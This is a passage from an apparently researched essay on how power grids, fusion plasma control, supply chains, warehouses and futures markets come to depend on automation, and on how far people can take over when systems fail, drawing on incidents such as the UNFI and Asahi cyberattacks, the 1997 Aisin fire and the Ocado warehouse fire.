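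It is hard to tell how much automatic reactors would have helped, because ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes many interacting factors. Spain allowed higher voltages than Portugal, which left little room before generators cut out, and several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Many wind and solar plants did not adjust to the voltage at all. UKERC points out that they were capable of it, but nobody had required it. Still, manual switching worked while the voltage changed over minutes and failed when it changed over seconds. The changes were faster partly because some of the newer plants can alter their output almost instantly.

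ENTSO-E's recommendations include stronger dynamic voltage control and defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes. These measures automate more of a control loop that people partly ran. People were still essential after the blackout, because they then had time to act. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

### Fusion plasma

Experimental fusion machines have begun to use AI in the modern sense, which none of the aircraft or grid systems above did. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its atoms. Stretching the plasma vertically makes it hold heat better, but the magnetic field needed to stretch it makes its position unstable. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026)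 explains that any vertical displacement then grows exponentially unless the magnets correct it.

Instabilities in a tokamak can grow within milliseconds. If, for example, the plasma's displacement doubled every millisecond, the delay limit would be 1.44 milliseconds. A plasma one millimetre out of place would be five centimetres out in under six milliseconds, while a person needs about 250 milliseconds just to press a button. The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego corrects the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second.

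Most machines do this with a PID controller, a standard formula that adds up corrections for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. It does not always succeed. Of 251 recent discharges (single runs) on EXL-50U, a Chinese machine, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Xing and colleagues attribute 77% of those disruptions to vertical displacement, which can put severe loads on the vessel.

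In 2022 researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used reinforcement learning to control plasmas in the Lausanne tokamak, TCV. They trained a neural network in a simulator, where it learned by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and then used it on real plasmas. Conventional shape control first reconstructs the plasma's outline from magnetic measurements and then computes corrections, whereas their network computed commands directly from the raw measurements.

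Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, did the same on DIII-D. Their network ran 4,000 times a second. In one discharge, they switched off the separate vertical control loop, which ran 20,000 times a second, after three seconds, and the control quality did not change. Later versions kept the plasma's centre within one centimetre of its target. But each controller worked with only one magnet wiring arrangement, and when the heating was stronger than in training, the plasma's edge moved closer to the wall.

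On the EXL-50U tokamak, Xing and colleagues let a learned controller take over control of the plasma's vertical position in more than ten discharges. In the seven they analysed, it was typically accurate to within one to five millimetres, about as good as the PID controller, and used less magnet voltage. In simulation, on a plasma it had not trained on, its accumulated error was about twice that of the PID controller until the researchers added a standard correction for accumulated error. In one of the real discharges it had control for 200 milliseconds, so the test would have ended before a person told to intervene at the start could act.

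Outside that window the ordinary control system ran the plasma. In the terms Shelby uses for firms, the AI in these experiments is substitutable because an older controller can run the plasma, but the automation as a whole is irreducible because no person can. Neural networks have since controlled the plasma's shape on Britain's MAST Upgrade, in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026), and again on TCV, in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026). The TCV researchers have not yet used theirs in routine operation.

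### Whether automation took anything from people

People have lost nothing in the control of grid frequency or elongated plasmas, because they never ran those loops. Mechanical governors were regulating steam engines before there were grids, and nobody has ever held an elongated plasma in place by hand. This is less true of aircraft, which the Wrights stabilised themselves, and it is false of Spain's reactors.

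Even where the argument holds, people may still have lost the ability to carry on the wider activity without the loop. A pilot who loses the autopilot in a stable aircraft can still fly it. The X-29's pilot also decided where to go, which was clearly a human task, but could fly the aircraft only while a computer corrected it dozens of times a second. Its designers removed the option of flying without a computer when they chose where to put the wings and the weight.

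Reversion in these cases therefore means changing the design. For the X-29, it would mean a different aircraft with the drag and weight its designers wanted to avoid. A grid full of heavy spinning generators would still need governors, so a redesign could at most give simpler automation more time to act. Trading systems and missile defences also outpace people, but rivals set their speed and could in principle agree to slow down, whereas no agreement can change how fast a grid's frequency falls.

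Tokamak operators can currently reduce their dependence on machine-speed control most easily. They can stop after any discharge without interrupting a city's electricity supply, and they can run a rounder plasma in the next one, although it will retain heat less well. A commercial power station that needed an elongated plasma to break even would not have that choice.

Designs could also come to depend on AI in particular. The TCV researchers suggest that their approach might allow accurate control without magnetic sensors inside the vessel. If a future reactor's builders left those sensors out to save money, and the neural network later proved unreliable, the operators might not be able to go back to a conventional controller, which needs the sensors' measurements, until they opened the machine and installed the sensors.

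## Supply chains without spare stock

Shops and factories have much longer than the operators of a fusion machine to react to a failure, because they can keep selling or producing until their stock runs out. Under just-in-time supply, a company takes small, frequent deliveries shortly before it needs the goods and keeps little in reserve. Toyota developed the method in the decades after the Second World War, and manufacturers and retailers elsewhere copied it because stock ties up money, takes up space and can spoil.

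### How automated ordering shrinks stocks

A shop holds some of its stock only because deliveries come in batches. A shop that sells 1,000 units a day and orders once a week receives 7,000 at a time, so this batch stock averages 3,500. Weekly ordering makes sense if every order takes a clerk's time. Once software can place an order at almost no cost, the shop can order daily and the average falls to 500.

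The rest is safety stock, which covers the days when customers buy more than the shop expected. The usual formula is

$$\text{safety stock} = z\,\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the daily forecast error, which measures how far a typical day's sales stray from the forecast. L is the number of days the stock has to cover, which is the delivery time plus the time between orders. High days and low days partly cancel out, so the uncertainty grows with the square root of L. The shop chooses z according to how rarely it is willing to run out. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a z of 2.33 means running out in one order cycle in 100.

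| Ordering | σ | L (days) | Safety stock | Average batch stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, nine-day delivery | 300 | 16 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 6,300 |
| Daily, three-day delivery | 300 | 4 | 1,400 | 500 | 1,900 |
| Daily, with forecast errors halved | 150 | 4 | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |

The shop has cut its stock from more than six days' sales to little more than one day's, and it runs out just as rarely as before.

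Predictable deliveries can matter more than quick ones. If L itself varies, with a standard deviation of s days, the formula becomes

$$z\sqrt{L\sigma^2 + d^2 s^2}$$

where d is average daily demand. With σ at 300, an L of four days that varies by two requires a safety stock of about 4,900. A dependable L of 16 days requires only 2,800. Systems that track lorries and send orders straight to the supplier therefore save stock even when they don't make any lorry faster.

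Machine learning affects this calculation mainly through σ, which it can lower by improving forecasts. Suppose the shop in the last row loses its forecasting model and goes back to its old method. Its σ returns to 300 while its safety stock is still 700, so it runs out in about 12 cycles in 100 instead of 1. This is inconvenient, but the shop can keep trading, and another 700 units of safety stock would bring the rate back down to 1 in 100.

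The formula covers ordinary variation in demand and assumes that orders keep going through, so it does not cover the loss of the ordering system. A week without deliveries uses 7,000 units, more than any sensible value of z would provide.

### Time to survive and time to recover

Simchi-Levi introduced two measures for this kind of disruption. In Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, time to recover is how long a disrupted site needs to return to full functionality. Time to survive is the longest the whole system can run without losing performance while that site is out. For a single product with stock S, daily demand d and a manual supply of m units a day, the time to survive is

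$$\frac{S}{d-m}$$

If m is at least as large as d, the stock never runs out. Otherwise customers go short whenever the time to recover, R, is longer than the time to survive, and the total shortage is (d − m)R − S.

If a company sells 1,000 units a day and can supply only 400 a day by hand, it draws 600 a day from stock while its ordering system is down. Three days of stock would last five days, and thirty days of stock would last fifty. In a seven-day outage, the company would end up 1,200 units short if it held three days of stock. If it held thirty, it would use 4,200 of its 30,000 units and fill every order.

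The table shows the time to survive in days when demand is 1,000 units a day.

| Stock | No manual supply | 400 a day by hand | 800 a day by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 30 days | 30 | 50 | 150 |

Cutting stock to a tenth cuts the time to survive to a tenth, regardless of how much people can supply by hand. If demand is 1,000 a day, losing a manual supply of 400 a day shortens that time by only two-fifths. Unless manual capacity is close to demand, thin stocks bring the shortage forward more than lost manual skill does. Once the stock is gone, manual capacity alone determines how bad the shortage is.

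Simchi-Levi and his colleagues built their model for Ford, which had about 4,400 direct supplier sites. Ford's managers estimated that an ordinary risk analysis of them all would take two or three years and be out of date when finished. Suppliers also tend to be optimistic about how fast they would recover. The model therefore starts with the time to survive. It calculates this by removing one site and finding the best use of the remaining stock and alternative suppliers. Ford then needs careful estimates of recovery time only for sites where the time to survive is short.

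The published data are disguised, so the numbers may not be Ford's own. They show many suppliers with a time to survive of less than a week. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 would have caused no lost sales if disrupted, and 408 would have caused very high losses of sales. Some of the largest exposures were in parts on which Ford spent little. The model also identifies suppliers with a very long time to survive, where Ford could save money by cutting stock, so a tool for finding weak points can also be used to remove buffers.

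### The attacks on UNFI and Asahi

United Natural Foods (UNFI) is an American wholesaler that supplies about 30,000 stores and other locations, including Whole Foods. It noticed unusual activity on its network on 5 June 2025 and shut the whole network down the next evening. Claims Journal (2025) reports that a forklift operator came to work that Friday and was sent home, because managers had no working system for telling staff to stay away. Some drivers came back on Sunday and prepared shipments with pen and paper. On Monday, four days after the discovery, a Whole Foods in Manhattan had no ice cream, white bread or yogurt on their usual shelves.

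National Co+op Grocers, a cooperative buying group, made special requests for its best-selling products and told its members this was the only way to get anything moving. Some pharmacies could not fill prescriptions, and some warehouses took orders on paper, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Empty shelves at grocery stores show food distribution network's vulnerability* (2025). UNFI (2025) announced that most distribution centres were shipping again by 13 June, still with manual workarounds.

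UNFI executives told investors in *United Natural Foods, Inc. Special Call* (2025) that electronic ordering returned on 16 June and the other core systems by 26 June. Several retailers said they did not get their previous level of service back until July, according to Food Trade News' *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI* (2025).

UNFI put the lost sales at $350 million to $400 million. Manual workarounds and spoiled food cost about another $20 million, and outside experts about $5 million. The lost sales equal four to five days' business for a company with annual sales of about $31.7 billion. If they all fell in the 20 days between the shutdown and 26 June, UNFI still made nearly four-fifths of its normal sales. That probably overstates what the manual work achieved, because shops restocking late in the month would have made up for some of the earlier gaps.

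The spoilage suggests that some of the missing food existed but was in the wrong place. Larger stocks would have helped with ice cream, but nobody can keep a thirty-day supply of fresh bread. Perishable goods have an inherently short time to survive, so the only ways to limit shortages are faster recovery or more capacity to work by hand.

Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, had a much longer outage. A ransomware attack, first reported on 29 September 2025, disabled the system that handled its orders and shipments in Japan. Production stopped for a time at most of its 30 Japanese plants, including six breweries, according to inside.beer's *Japan* (2025). Staff visited customers to write down their orders and also took orders by phone and fax. Red Hot Cyber reports that the company stopped taking new orders for alcohol so that it could ship the ones it already had. Like the hospitals in Boston,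 Asahi put urgent work first, giving priority to products such as infant formula and baby food (Best, 2025, *Asahi reports double digit sales declines after cyberattack*).

How much Asahi managed by hand is unclear. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that shipments were at 10% of normal more than a month after the attack. But Claims Journal's *Asahi Sales Drop Worsens as Cyber Hack Disruption Lingers* (2025) gives the company's sales results, in which October alcohol sales were down by nearly 10%. The two figures cannot both describe the whole business. The sales results seem more reliable, and the shipment figure may cover only some products or be a mistake.

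Alcohol sales then got worse, falling by more than 20% in November because Asahi struggled to ship year-end gifts. The drop in soft drink sales narrowed from about 40% in October to about 25% in November. The year-end rush seems to have pushed demand further beyond what staff could handle by hand, and December is normally the strongest month for the company's main beer. In December, Asahi still expected to take until February to restore most of its supply chain. Even thirty days of stock would have run out long before then unless staff could meet most of the demand by hand.

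Both companies lost their own systems, but many companies can also lose a system they share. In November 2024 a ransomware attack on Blue Yonder, which sells supply-chain software, disrupted the systems that British supermarkets including Morrisons and Sainsbury's used in their fresh-food warehouses. It also forced some Starbucks stores in North America to go back to scheduling staff on paper, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. Shelby worries about the same shared exposure to AI suppliers, although none of these three attacks was a failure of AI.

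### The fire at Aisin

On 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed the production lines at an Aisin Seiki factory in Kariya, Japan, that made nearly all of Toyota's P-valves. These valves control the pressure on a car's rear brakes, and the factory made 32,500 a day for Toyota and several other carmakers. Its specialised machines would take months to replace.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997), in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, report that there were two or three days' worth of valves in stock. Reitman (1997), in *Toyota Motor Shows Its Mettle After Fire Destroys Parts Plant*, says that most Toyota plants had only four hours' supply. Both may be right if the larger figure includes valves elsewhere in the supply chain. On Tuesday and Wednesday nearly all of the Toyota group's assembly plants were shut. Isuzu was not affected because it had five days of valves and could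 switch production to models that used a different valve.

The plants began to reopen on Thursday. By the following Monday they were making 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, and a week later they were back to the planned 15,500. Aisin was then making less than a tenth of the valves. About 70 other firms, most of which had never made one before, made the rest.

Aisin started faxing design drawings to volunteers the day after the fire. Its own lines had used machines built only for this valve, but the volunteers used machining centres, which are general-purpose machine tools programmable to cut many shapes. The drawings left out details that a newcomer needed, and Aisin could not supply them because it did not know how to make the valve on a machining centre either. The volunteers worked out the programs and found or made their own drills. Denso, a large maker of car parts, set aside about 40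 machining centres and shared its solutions with the others through Aisin. Another supplier, Kayaba, gave the work to three small prototype shops, one with six employees.

The emergency production was too inefficient to be acceptable in normal times. Brother, a maker of sewing machines, spent about 500 hours of labour adapting a milling machine to make 40 valves a day, each taking ten minutes to machine and five to inspect. The first 1,000 usable valves reached Toyota late on Wednesday, followed by 3,000 on Thursday and 5,000 on Friday. In the formula, m rose from zero to several thousand a day within a week.

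The suppliers still made the valves by machine, however. They replaced Aisin's specialised machines with general-purpose ones, which were often computer-controlled, and a lot of extra labour. So the fire is good evidence that a supply chain with thin stocks can recover quickly, but weaker evidence that people can take over from machines.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet put the recovery down to the way the Toyota group normally works. Its suppliers exchange staff, study production problems together and are used to solving them without waiting for instructions. They started work without agreeing a price, trusting that Aisin would pay their costs, which it did. They also had a financial interest in helping, since most were losing money every day that Toyota was closed, and a firm that refused might have lost future business.

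The paper also argues that just-in-time supply itself prepared them. With little stock, even a small fault quickly stops the line, so workers get constant practice at fixing faults. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from interviews with managers at six firms, all of which had taken part in the recovery. Many other firms had declined to help because they judged their equipment or skills not good enough, and some of them presumably worked just-in-time too.

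The kind of loss also mattered. The fire destroyed Aisin's machines but left the drawings, the orders and other firms' factories intact, so another firm could take over part of the work with a faxed drawing and a few days of experiments. UNFI still had its warehouses and lorries, but it had cut itself off from the systems its staff used to find out what to load, and no outside firm could have done the work of those systems from a faxed document.

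Toyota kept its thin stocks, and rough arithmetic supports the decision. The stoppage cost it about 70,000 vehicles and 160 billion yen in revenue, or 2.3 million yen a vehicle. It recovered most of the output through overtime, leaving a loss of 20 to 30 billion yen. If parts made up half the price of a vehicle and holding stock cost 10% of its value each year, ten days' stock of every part would have tied up nearly 180 billion yen and cost about 18 billion a year. That would have paid only if such a disaster happened every year or two.

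Ten days' stock of the valve alone would have cost under 50 million yen a year, a bargain if Toyota had known in advance which of the 30,000 parts in a vehicle to stock. Ford's model can help with that choice by finding the cheap parts with a short time to survive. Toyota later tried instead to cut the time to recover to two weeks throughout its supply chain, according to SCDigest.

### Stocks since 2020

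In February 2020 Simchi-Levi and a colleague used these measures to estimate when typical companies would run out of parts because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They predicted that the effect would peak in mid-March and force thousands of plants in the United States and Europe to slow down or close. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) says that news reports in the week of 16 March confirmed this. But some plants closed that week to protect their workers, so the reports are weaker evidence for the prediction than they seem.

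On one broad measure, US companies refilled their stocks after the pandemic without building much of an extra reserve. The Census Bureau's ratio of business inventories to monthly sales was about 1.4 before the pandemic. It fell below 1.3 in 2021, as companies sold goods faster than they could replace them, and was back to nearly 1.4 by 2023. Companies could still be holding larger reserves of particular goods, such as computer chips, offset by smaller stocks of others.

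A ratio of 1.4 means stock equal to about six weeks of sales, but that includes raw materials, half-finished goods and finished products held by manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers. A supermarket can still run out of yogurt in four days because it can't sell what is in somebody else's warehouse, and without working software the warehouse staff may not know that the shop needs it.

### Thin stocks without software

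Lean production, which includes just-in-time supply, does not depend on modern software. Toyota built its system around the kanban, a card that travels with a batch of parts and signals the previous stage to make more when the batch is used up. When Taiho, another Toyota supplier, made emergency valves in 1997, it used kanban and delivered eight batches a day because its managers knew no other way to work. Automation before the fire had made the supply chain dependent on specialised machines, but people could still read the cards and telephone each other.

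In the formula, lean production reduces S, and automated ordering can reduce both S and m. Automated ordering makes small daily orders worthwhile for a wholesaler with thousands of customers, where cards would be tedious, and it removes the clerks who took the orders. Suppose a company with thirty days of stock and a manual supply of 400 units a day automates until it has 1.2 days of stock and can supply 100 units a day by hand. Its time to survive drops from 50 days to 1.3. Keeping only the clerks would have given it two days, and keeping only the stock would have given it 33.

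Stock is also the easier of the two to restore, at least for one company acting alone. To go from three days of stock to thirty over three months, a company has to order 30% more than it sells for the whole period. If all its competitors do the same, their suppliers face a 30% jump in orders that will disappear three months later, and few suppliers would build a factory to meet it.

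## Warehouses only software can navigate

The attack on UNFI left its staff unable to find out what to load. In many warehouses built for online shopping, staff also can't tell where the goods are when the computers fail.

These warehouses use chaotic storage, also called random storage, in which staff put each arriving item in any free space and record the location in a database. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A place for EVERYTHING* describes this system at Amazon's warehouse in Reno, Nevada, where workers log each item's bin with a hand scanner. Workers choose every location, but the database is the only record of their choices. Items aren't grouped by type, so nobody can find a toothbrush by going to a toothbrush aisle.

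### Why companies store goods at random

Fixed locations waste space. A shelf reserved for one product has to hold its largest delivery, and it empties as the product sells, so on average it is about half full. *A Case Study on Optimization of Warehouses* (2021) also puts average use at half of capacity. With chaotic storage, the next arrival can fill any gap straight away. Thousands of products arrive on different days, so the total stock stays fairly steady and the building can run nearly full. Amazon reportedly fitted twice as many items into the same space after it switched, according to AllAboutLean's *Storage Strategies*.

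Returned goods add to the advantage. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, a study of the main warehouse of an online women's clothing retailer in California, Batt and Gallino (2018) note that online clothing shops commonly get 20 to 30% of their goods back. A warehouse with fixed locations has to keep space open for these returns.

Random placement shortens walks only when the warehouse also spreads each product over many bins, so that one of them is usually near the worker. *Scattered Storage* analyses a strategy with this aim. On a square floor with sides of 200 metres, two random points are just over 100 metres apart on average. If a product is in 50 random places, the nearest is typically about 15 metres from the worker.

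Mixing products can also prevent mistakes. *Random stow* (2018), a blog post, describes an Amazon rule against putting similar items side by side, because a hurried worker might take the wrong one. Batt and Gallino offer some indirect support, since a green dress is much easier to find among black trousers than a pair of black jeans. They measured speed rather than errors, though, and found that picks took up to 16% longer as bins became more crowded, going from 9 garments per foot to 22.

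### Searching without the index

Suppose a warehouse has a million bins and a product is in 50 of them. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A searcher without the index opens bins in random order. The 50 right bins divide the others into 51 stretches of equal average length, so with N bins, K of which hold the product, the average number opened is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1} = \frac{1{,}000{,}001}{51} \approx 19{,}600$$

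At five seconds a bin, that takes 27 hours. If the searcher earns $25 an hour, finding one tube of toothpaste costs about $680. A hundred searchers would find it in about 16 minutes, at the same cost.

In a warehouse sorted by product number, the searcher could open a bin in the middle, see whether the product comes earlier or later, and rule out half the building. Repeating this twenty times would be enough to find the product, and would take under two minutes plus walking time. Signs on the aisles would make the search quicker.

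The 27-hour figure exaggerates the damage when many orders are waiting, because a searcher can look for all of them at once. With 1,000 different products on the list, each in 50 bins, about one bin in twenty contains a listed product. After 45,000 bins the searcher would have found about 90% of the products, at an average of four minutes each. With the index, pickers in the Californian warehouse needed 49 seconds for each garment, including the walk. The four-minute average also assumes five seconds per bin, but nobody can compare a full bin with a list of 1,000 products that quickly, and bins in the Californian warehouse held 47 garments on average.

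In April 2021, ransomware left Bakker Logistiek, a Dutch company that stores and transports food, unable to see which products were where in its warehouses, receive orders or plan transport. About 250 drivers, half the total, could not set out, and some Albert Heijn supermarkets ran out of packaged cheese, according to Supply Chain Movement's *Hack at logistics service provider causes cheese shortage*. ThreatDown's *Ransomware disrupts food supply chain, Exchange exploitation suspected* reports that staff used pen and paper until the systems were back. It is unclear whether Bakker placed its pallets at random. Either way, being unable to receive orders or plan transport would have stopped much of the work.

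### When people cannot reach the shelves

The Reno and Californian warehouses are walk-in sites, where people need the index but can reach every bin on foot. Other warehouses limit that access to varying degrees.

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, the shelves are on movable units called pods. A robot drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a worker at the edge of the storage zone, who picks or stows items by hand. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) explains that the robot then usually leaves the pod in a different place, so the software has to track both which pod holds an item and where that pod is. People cannot safely walk among the pods while robots are moving them. If all the robots stopped, trained staff could perhaps reach some of the shelves, but Amazon laid out the floor for robots and packed it tightly, in a design that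 holds 40% more stock.

Grid warehouses have no aisles. Ocado, a British online grocer, opened one in Andover in the 2010s, with two grids each about 120 metres long, 80 wide and 6 high. Crates of groceries stood in stacks, and robots on top lifted them out. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) says the grids "were not designed for human access".

At 1:41 a.m. on 5 February 2019, an electrical fault set fire to a robot that was charging. The automatic detection system missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it more than half an hour later. Staff tried to put it out and switched the sprinklers off for five minutes. Nobody called the fire service until an hour after the fire started. Insurance Journal reports that firefighters cut holes in the roof but could not reach the centre of the fire. The building burned for four days and was a total loss.

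Ocado stopped fulfilling orders from Andover that morning, delivered those that had already left, and later planned to rebuild. The fire cost the company £100 million, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

The delay and the sprinklers make it hard to say how much the grid itself was to blame. Warehouses with aisles burn down too, although the aisles separate the racks. The fire service concluded in a follow-up report, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), that nothing it or its partners could have done would have saved the building. The fire shows how little a trained crew could do inside a grid in an emergency, but not whether people could have emptied an intact one by hand, because it destroyed the goods.

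A cyberattack in October 2023 disabled the British Library's computer systems, leaving its collection undamaged but much of it out of reach. Staff in the reading rooms switched to paper requests, and the Library paused deliveries from Boston Spa in Yorkshire, which holds more than 75% of the collection, according to Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026). Some of the Boston Spa stores are automated. In Times Higher Education's *How the British Library cyberattack disrupted research*, a reader who wanted old newspapers from a low-oxygen store there said that "you actually need a robot to retrieve them".

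Readers could still request items that staff could fetch, on paper and with waits of about two hours. The British Library restored a searchable catalogue in January 2024 (British Library, 2024), but items on nearly 262 kilometres of shelving at Boston Spa were still unavailable that summer, Computer Weekly reports. The newspaper building reopened nearly a year after the attack, according to Fine Books & Collections' *British Library Cyber Attack* (2024). A catalogue lists what a library owns but may not record which crate or shelf in an automated store holds it, so readers were missing location records as well as the robots. If people had been able to walk along those shelves, the Library could probably have reopened some of them much sooner.

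### Losing the index and losing the optimiser

A warehouse may also have an optimiser, software that decides which items to pick next, from which bins, and in what order. Losing it matters much less than losing the index, at least in a walk-in warehouse. The Californian retailer had no route optimiser when Batt and Gallino collected their data. A laptop on each picker's cart listed each garment's number, photograph and bin, sorted by bin number. Batt and Gallino estimate that smarter routes and assignments would raise productivity by about 5%. A walk-in warehouse that kept only a copy of its index could therefore go on picking by hand, though slowly if staff had to look up every bin themselves.

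A robotic warehouse depends much more on its optimiser. Amazon's optimiser recalculates the robots' schedule every minute, and the robots do not move without instructions. Allgor and colleagues redesigned this algorithm in 2015, cutting the distance robots travel per item by 62% and the number of robots needed by 31%.

Amazon could in principle run the older, simpler algorithm in an emergency. But if capacity is proportional to the number of robots, a warehouse with 31% fewer robots could handle only about 69% of its normal volume that way. By using fewer robots, Amazon gave up the spare capacity it would need to handle normal volume with the old software. The newer algorithm comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and is not AI in the modern sense.

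In the robotic and grid warehouses, staff with a surviving index would know which pod or crate they wanted but would have no practical way to get it by hand. For example, if a six-metre grid held crates 30 centimetres high, each stack would have 20 of them. A crew working from the top would lift out ten or eleven on average to get the right one, which would take about 20 minutes at two minutes a lift, and would then have to put the others back.

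### What it would cost to restore access

The table gives rough estimates for a walk-in warehouse with a million bins and ten million items, where 200 people are available at $25 an hour.

| Remedy | Assumption | Cost | Time needed after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed index | One line per item, 200,000 pages | $4,000 per printing | None, if it is recent |
| Offline copy on laptops | Updated every hour | A few thousand dollars | None |
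| Full recount | 3 seconds per item | $210,000 | 5 shifts |
| Re-sorting by product | 1 minute per item | $4.2 million | 5 months |

A copy of the index goes out of date as goods move. If the warehouse ships 500,000 items a day, about 5% of the entries in a day-old copy are wrong, compared with about 0.2% in an hour-old one. Scattering each product across 50 bins helps, because a picker who finds one bin empty can try another. While the system is down, staff would also have to cross off what they take.

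A recount is feasible for a small site. At the same speed, twenty people could count the Californian warehouse's 180,000 garments in one shift. But a recount needs a working database to hold the results, and the goods can't move during the count. Re-sorting is harder because fixed locations need about twice the space, so a full warehouse would need a second building of the same size.

The offline copy is by far the cheapest remedy, but it must be kept where whatever disables the original can't reach it. Ransomware forced Askul, a Japanese supplier of office and household goods, to stop taking and shipping orders on 19 October 2025. The attack encrypted both the systems that ran its distribution centres and their backups, which were in the same data centre, according to Trend Micro's *アスクル株式会社のランサムウェア攻撃被害報告書を読み解く* (2025). It also disrupted deliveries for the retailer behind the Muji brand,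 which had outsourced its logistics to Askul.

Askul began trial shipments of some goods ten days after the attack and took limited orders in the meantime, according to SC Media's *Askul corporation restores operations after ransomware attack and data breach*. It resumed shipping with its logistics system only on 17 December, from just two centres, with eight more to follow, according to Jiji Press' *Askul Resumes System-Based Shipments after Cyberattack* (2025).

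Some warehouse software suppliers now sell equipment that keeps a site running when its connection to a remote data centre fails. FreightWaves' *Warehouses face $100K-hour downtime risk as cloud outages mount* reports that one of them, Synergy Logistics, found in a survey that nearly half of operators had had automated equipment stand idle because of software or connection failures. Synergy has a commercial interest in that result, but the equipment is sensible for walk-in warehouses if it is properly separate from the main network.

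### State that people can read

People can read a system's state only if it is kept in a form they can use. In a warehouse sorted by product, the arrangement of the goods shows where things are, so anyone who can read a sign can find them. The suppliers who used kanban cards kept their system's state on the cards. A chaotic warehouse may have a more accurate record than either, but people can use it only through a computer.

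Having plenty of staff does not solve this. People still handle the goods in Amazon's warehouses, and some of the Californian pickers had handled tens of thousands of garments, but that experience would not tell them where today's stock is. A written record may not help either. A printout of the index sorted by bin would list every location, but finding one product would mean reading about 3,900 pages on average. Code that AI has written and few people have read can be unusable in the same way.

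Companies can use chaotic storage and still leave workers able to tell roughly where an item is without software. The Californian retailer divides its clothes into four zones by size, with 1,000 bins in each. If its computers failed, a picker looking for one of ten identical medium dresses would open about 90 bins on average, compared with about 360 if the sizes were mixed. The zones waste some space, because a large dress can't go in an empty spot in the small zone.

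## Financial markets after the trading floors closed

Anyone standing in a trading pit could see and hear the state of the market. Electronic exchanges keep that state in a computer, and their customers now depend on the prices it sends out all day and most of the night.

The best-known trading pits were in Chicago's futures exchanges. A futures contract commits two parties to trade something, such as corn or a basket of shares, at a set price on a set date. Businesses use these contracts to protect themselves against price changes. CME Group, one of the largest exchange companies, was formed from two Chicago rivals, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Chicago Board of Trade.

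### How a pit and an order book match orders

A pit was a stepped ring crowded with brokers, who acted for customers, and traders, who dealt for themselves. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015) describes their hand signals. Palms toward the body meant a bid to buy, and palms away meant an offer to sell. Fingers held vertically showed the quantity, and fingers held horizontally showed only the last digit of the price, because everyone knew the rest. Two people made a deal by shouting or catching each other's eye, and anyone who later denied one lost the trust of the pit. In slow-moving pits, brokers often shared a large order among several traders quoting the same price.

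An electronic order book is a list of every outstanding bid and offer. A program called the matching engine pairs each incoming order with the best price on the other side. It is conventional software, with no AI in the modern sense.

When several orders share the best price, the engine needs a rule for dividing trades among them. Suppose B bids for 20 contracts, A then bids for 40 at the same price, and somebody offers to sell 30. Under "first in, first out", B gets 20 and A gets 10. Under the pro-rata rule, which divides the offer in proportion to the size of each bid, A gets 20 and B gets 10. CME's electronic system, Globex, started with the first rule. It later switched its interest-rate futures to the second, because a few huge orders could sit at the front of the queue all day.

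Globex began in 1992 as an after-hours service because the pit traders would not let it compete with them. That changed in 1997 with the E-mini, a contract on the S&P 500 share index that traded on screens while the pit was open and was worth a fifth of the pit contract. Whenever the two prices drifted apart, traders bought the cheaper contract and sold the more expensive one, which in effect made the pit and the screen a single market. The gaps lasted only moments, so firms soon wrote programs to make these trades instead of people.

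### How the pits stopped being a fallback

For some years, trading moved to the pits when Globex failed. Finextra's *Traders head for the pits as Globex falls over* describes a five-hour outage in which many firms sent their orders to the S&P 500 pit. In another failure, crude oil trading moved to the floors in New York and Chicago, according to Fox Business' *Crude Futures Resume Electronic Trading*.

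By 8 April 2014 the pits were much emptier. *Faulty technology triggered CME trading outage* (Damouni and Polansek, 2014) reports that electronic trading, which normally handled about 95% of grain volume, stopped that day in 31 agricultural markets just before the daily close. To replace it fully, the grain pits would have had to handle about 20 times their usual business without warning.

Reuters' *CME Group trading outage exposes weakened trading floor* (2014) reports that some orders went unfilled because there were too few brokers. The December corn contract settled at $5.13 a bushel, although nobody had traded it above $5.10 that day. CME had calculated the price from a few pit trades that linked the December contract to another month's. The error affected even contract holders who had not traded that day, because the exchange uses settlement prices to calculate their daily gains and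 losses.

Several brokers argued that CME should have closed the pits as well, and a grain trade association asked it to do so in future outages. CME's chairman, Terry Duffy, refused, saying that most customers could reach the floor. An analysis of trading data partly supported him, showing that pit traders had largely replaced the screens in some markets, according to Reuters' *CME vows to keep trading pits open if electronic platform fails*. The pits had partly worked as a fallback, but with few people and for less than two hours.

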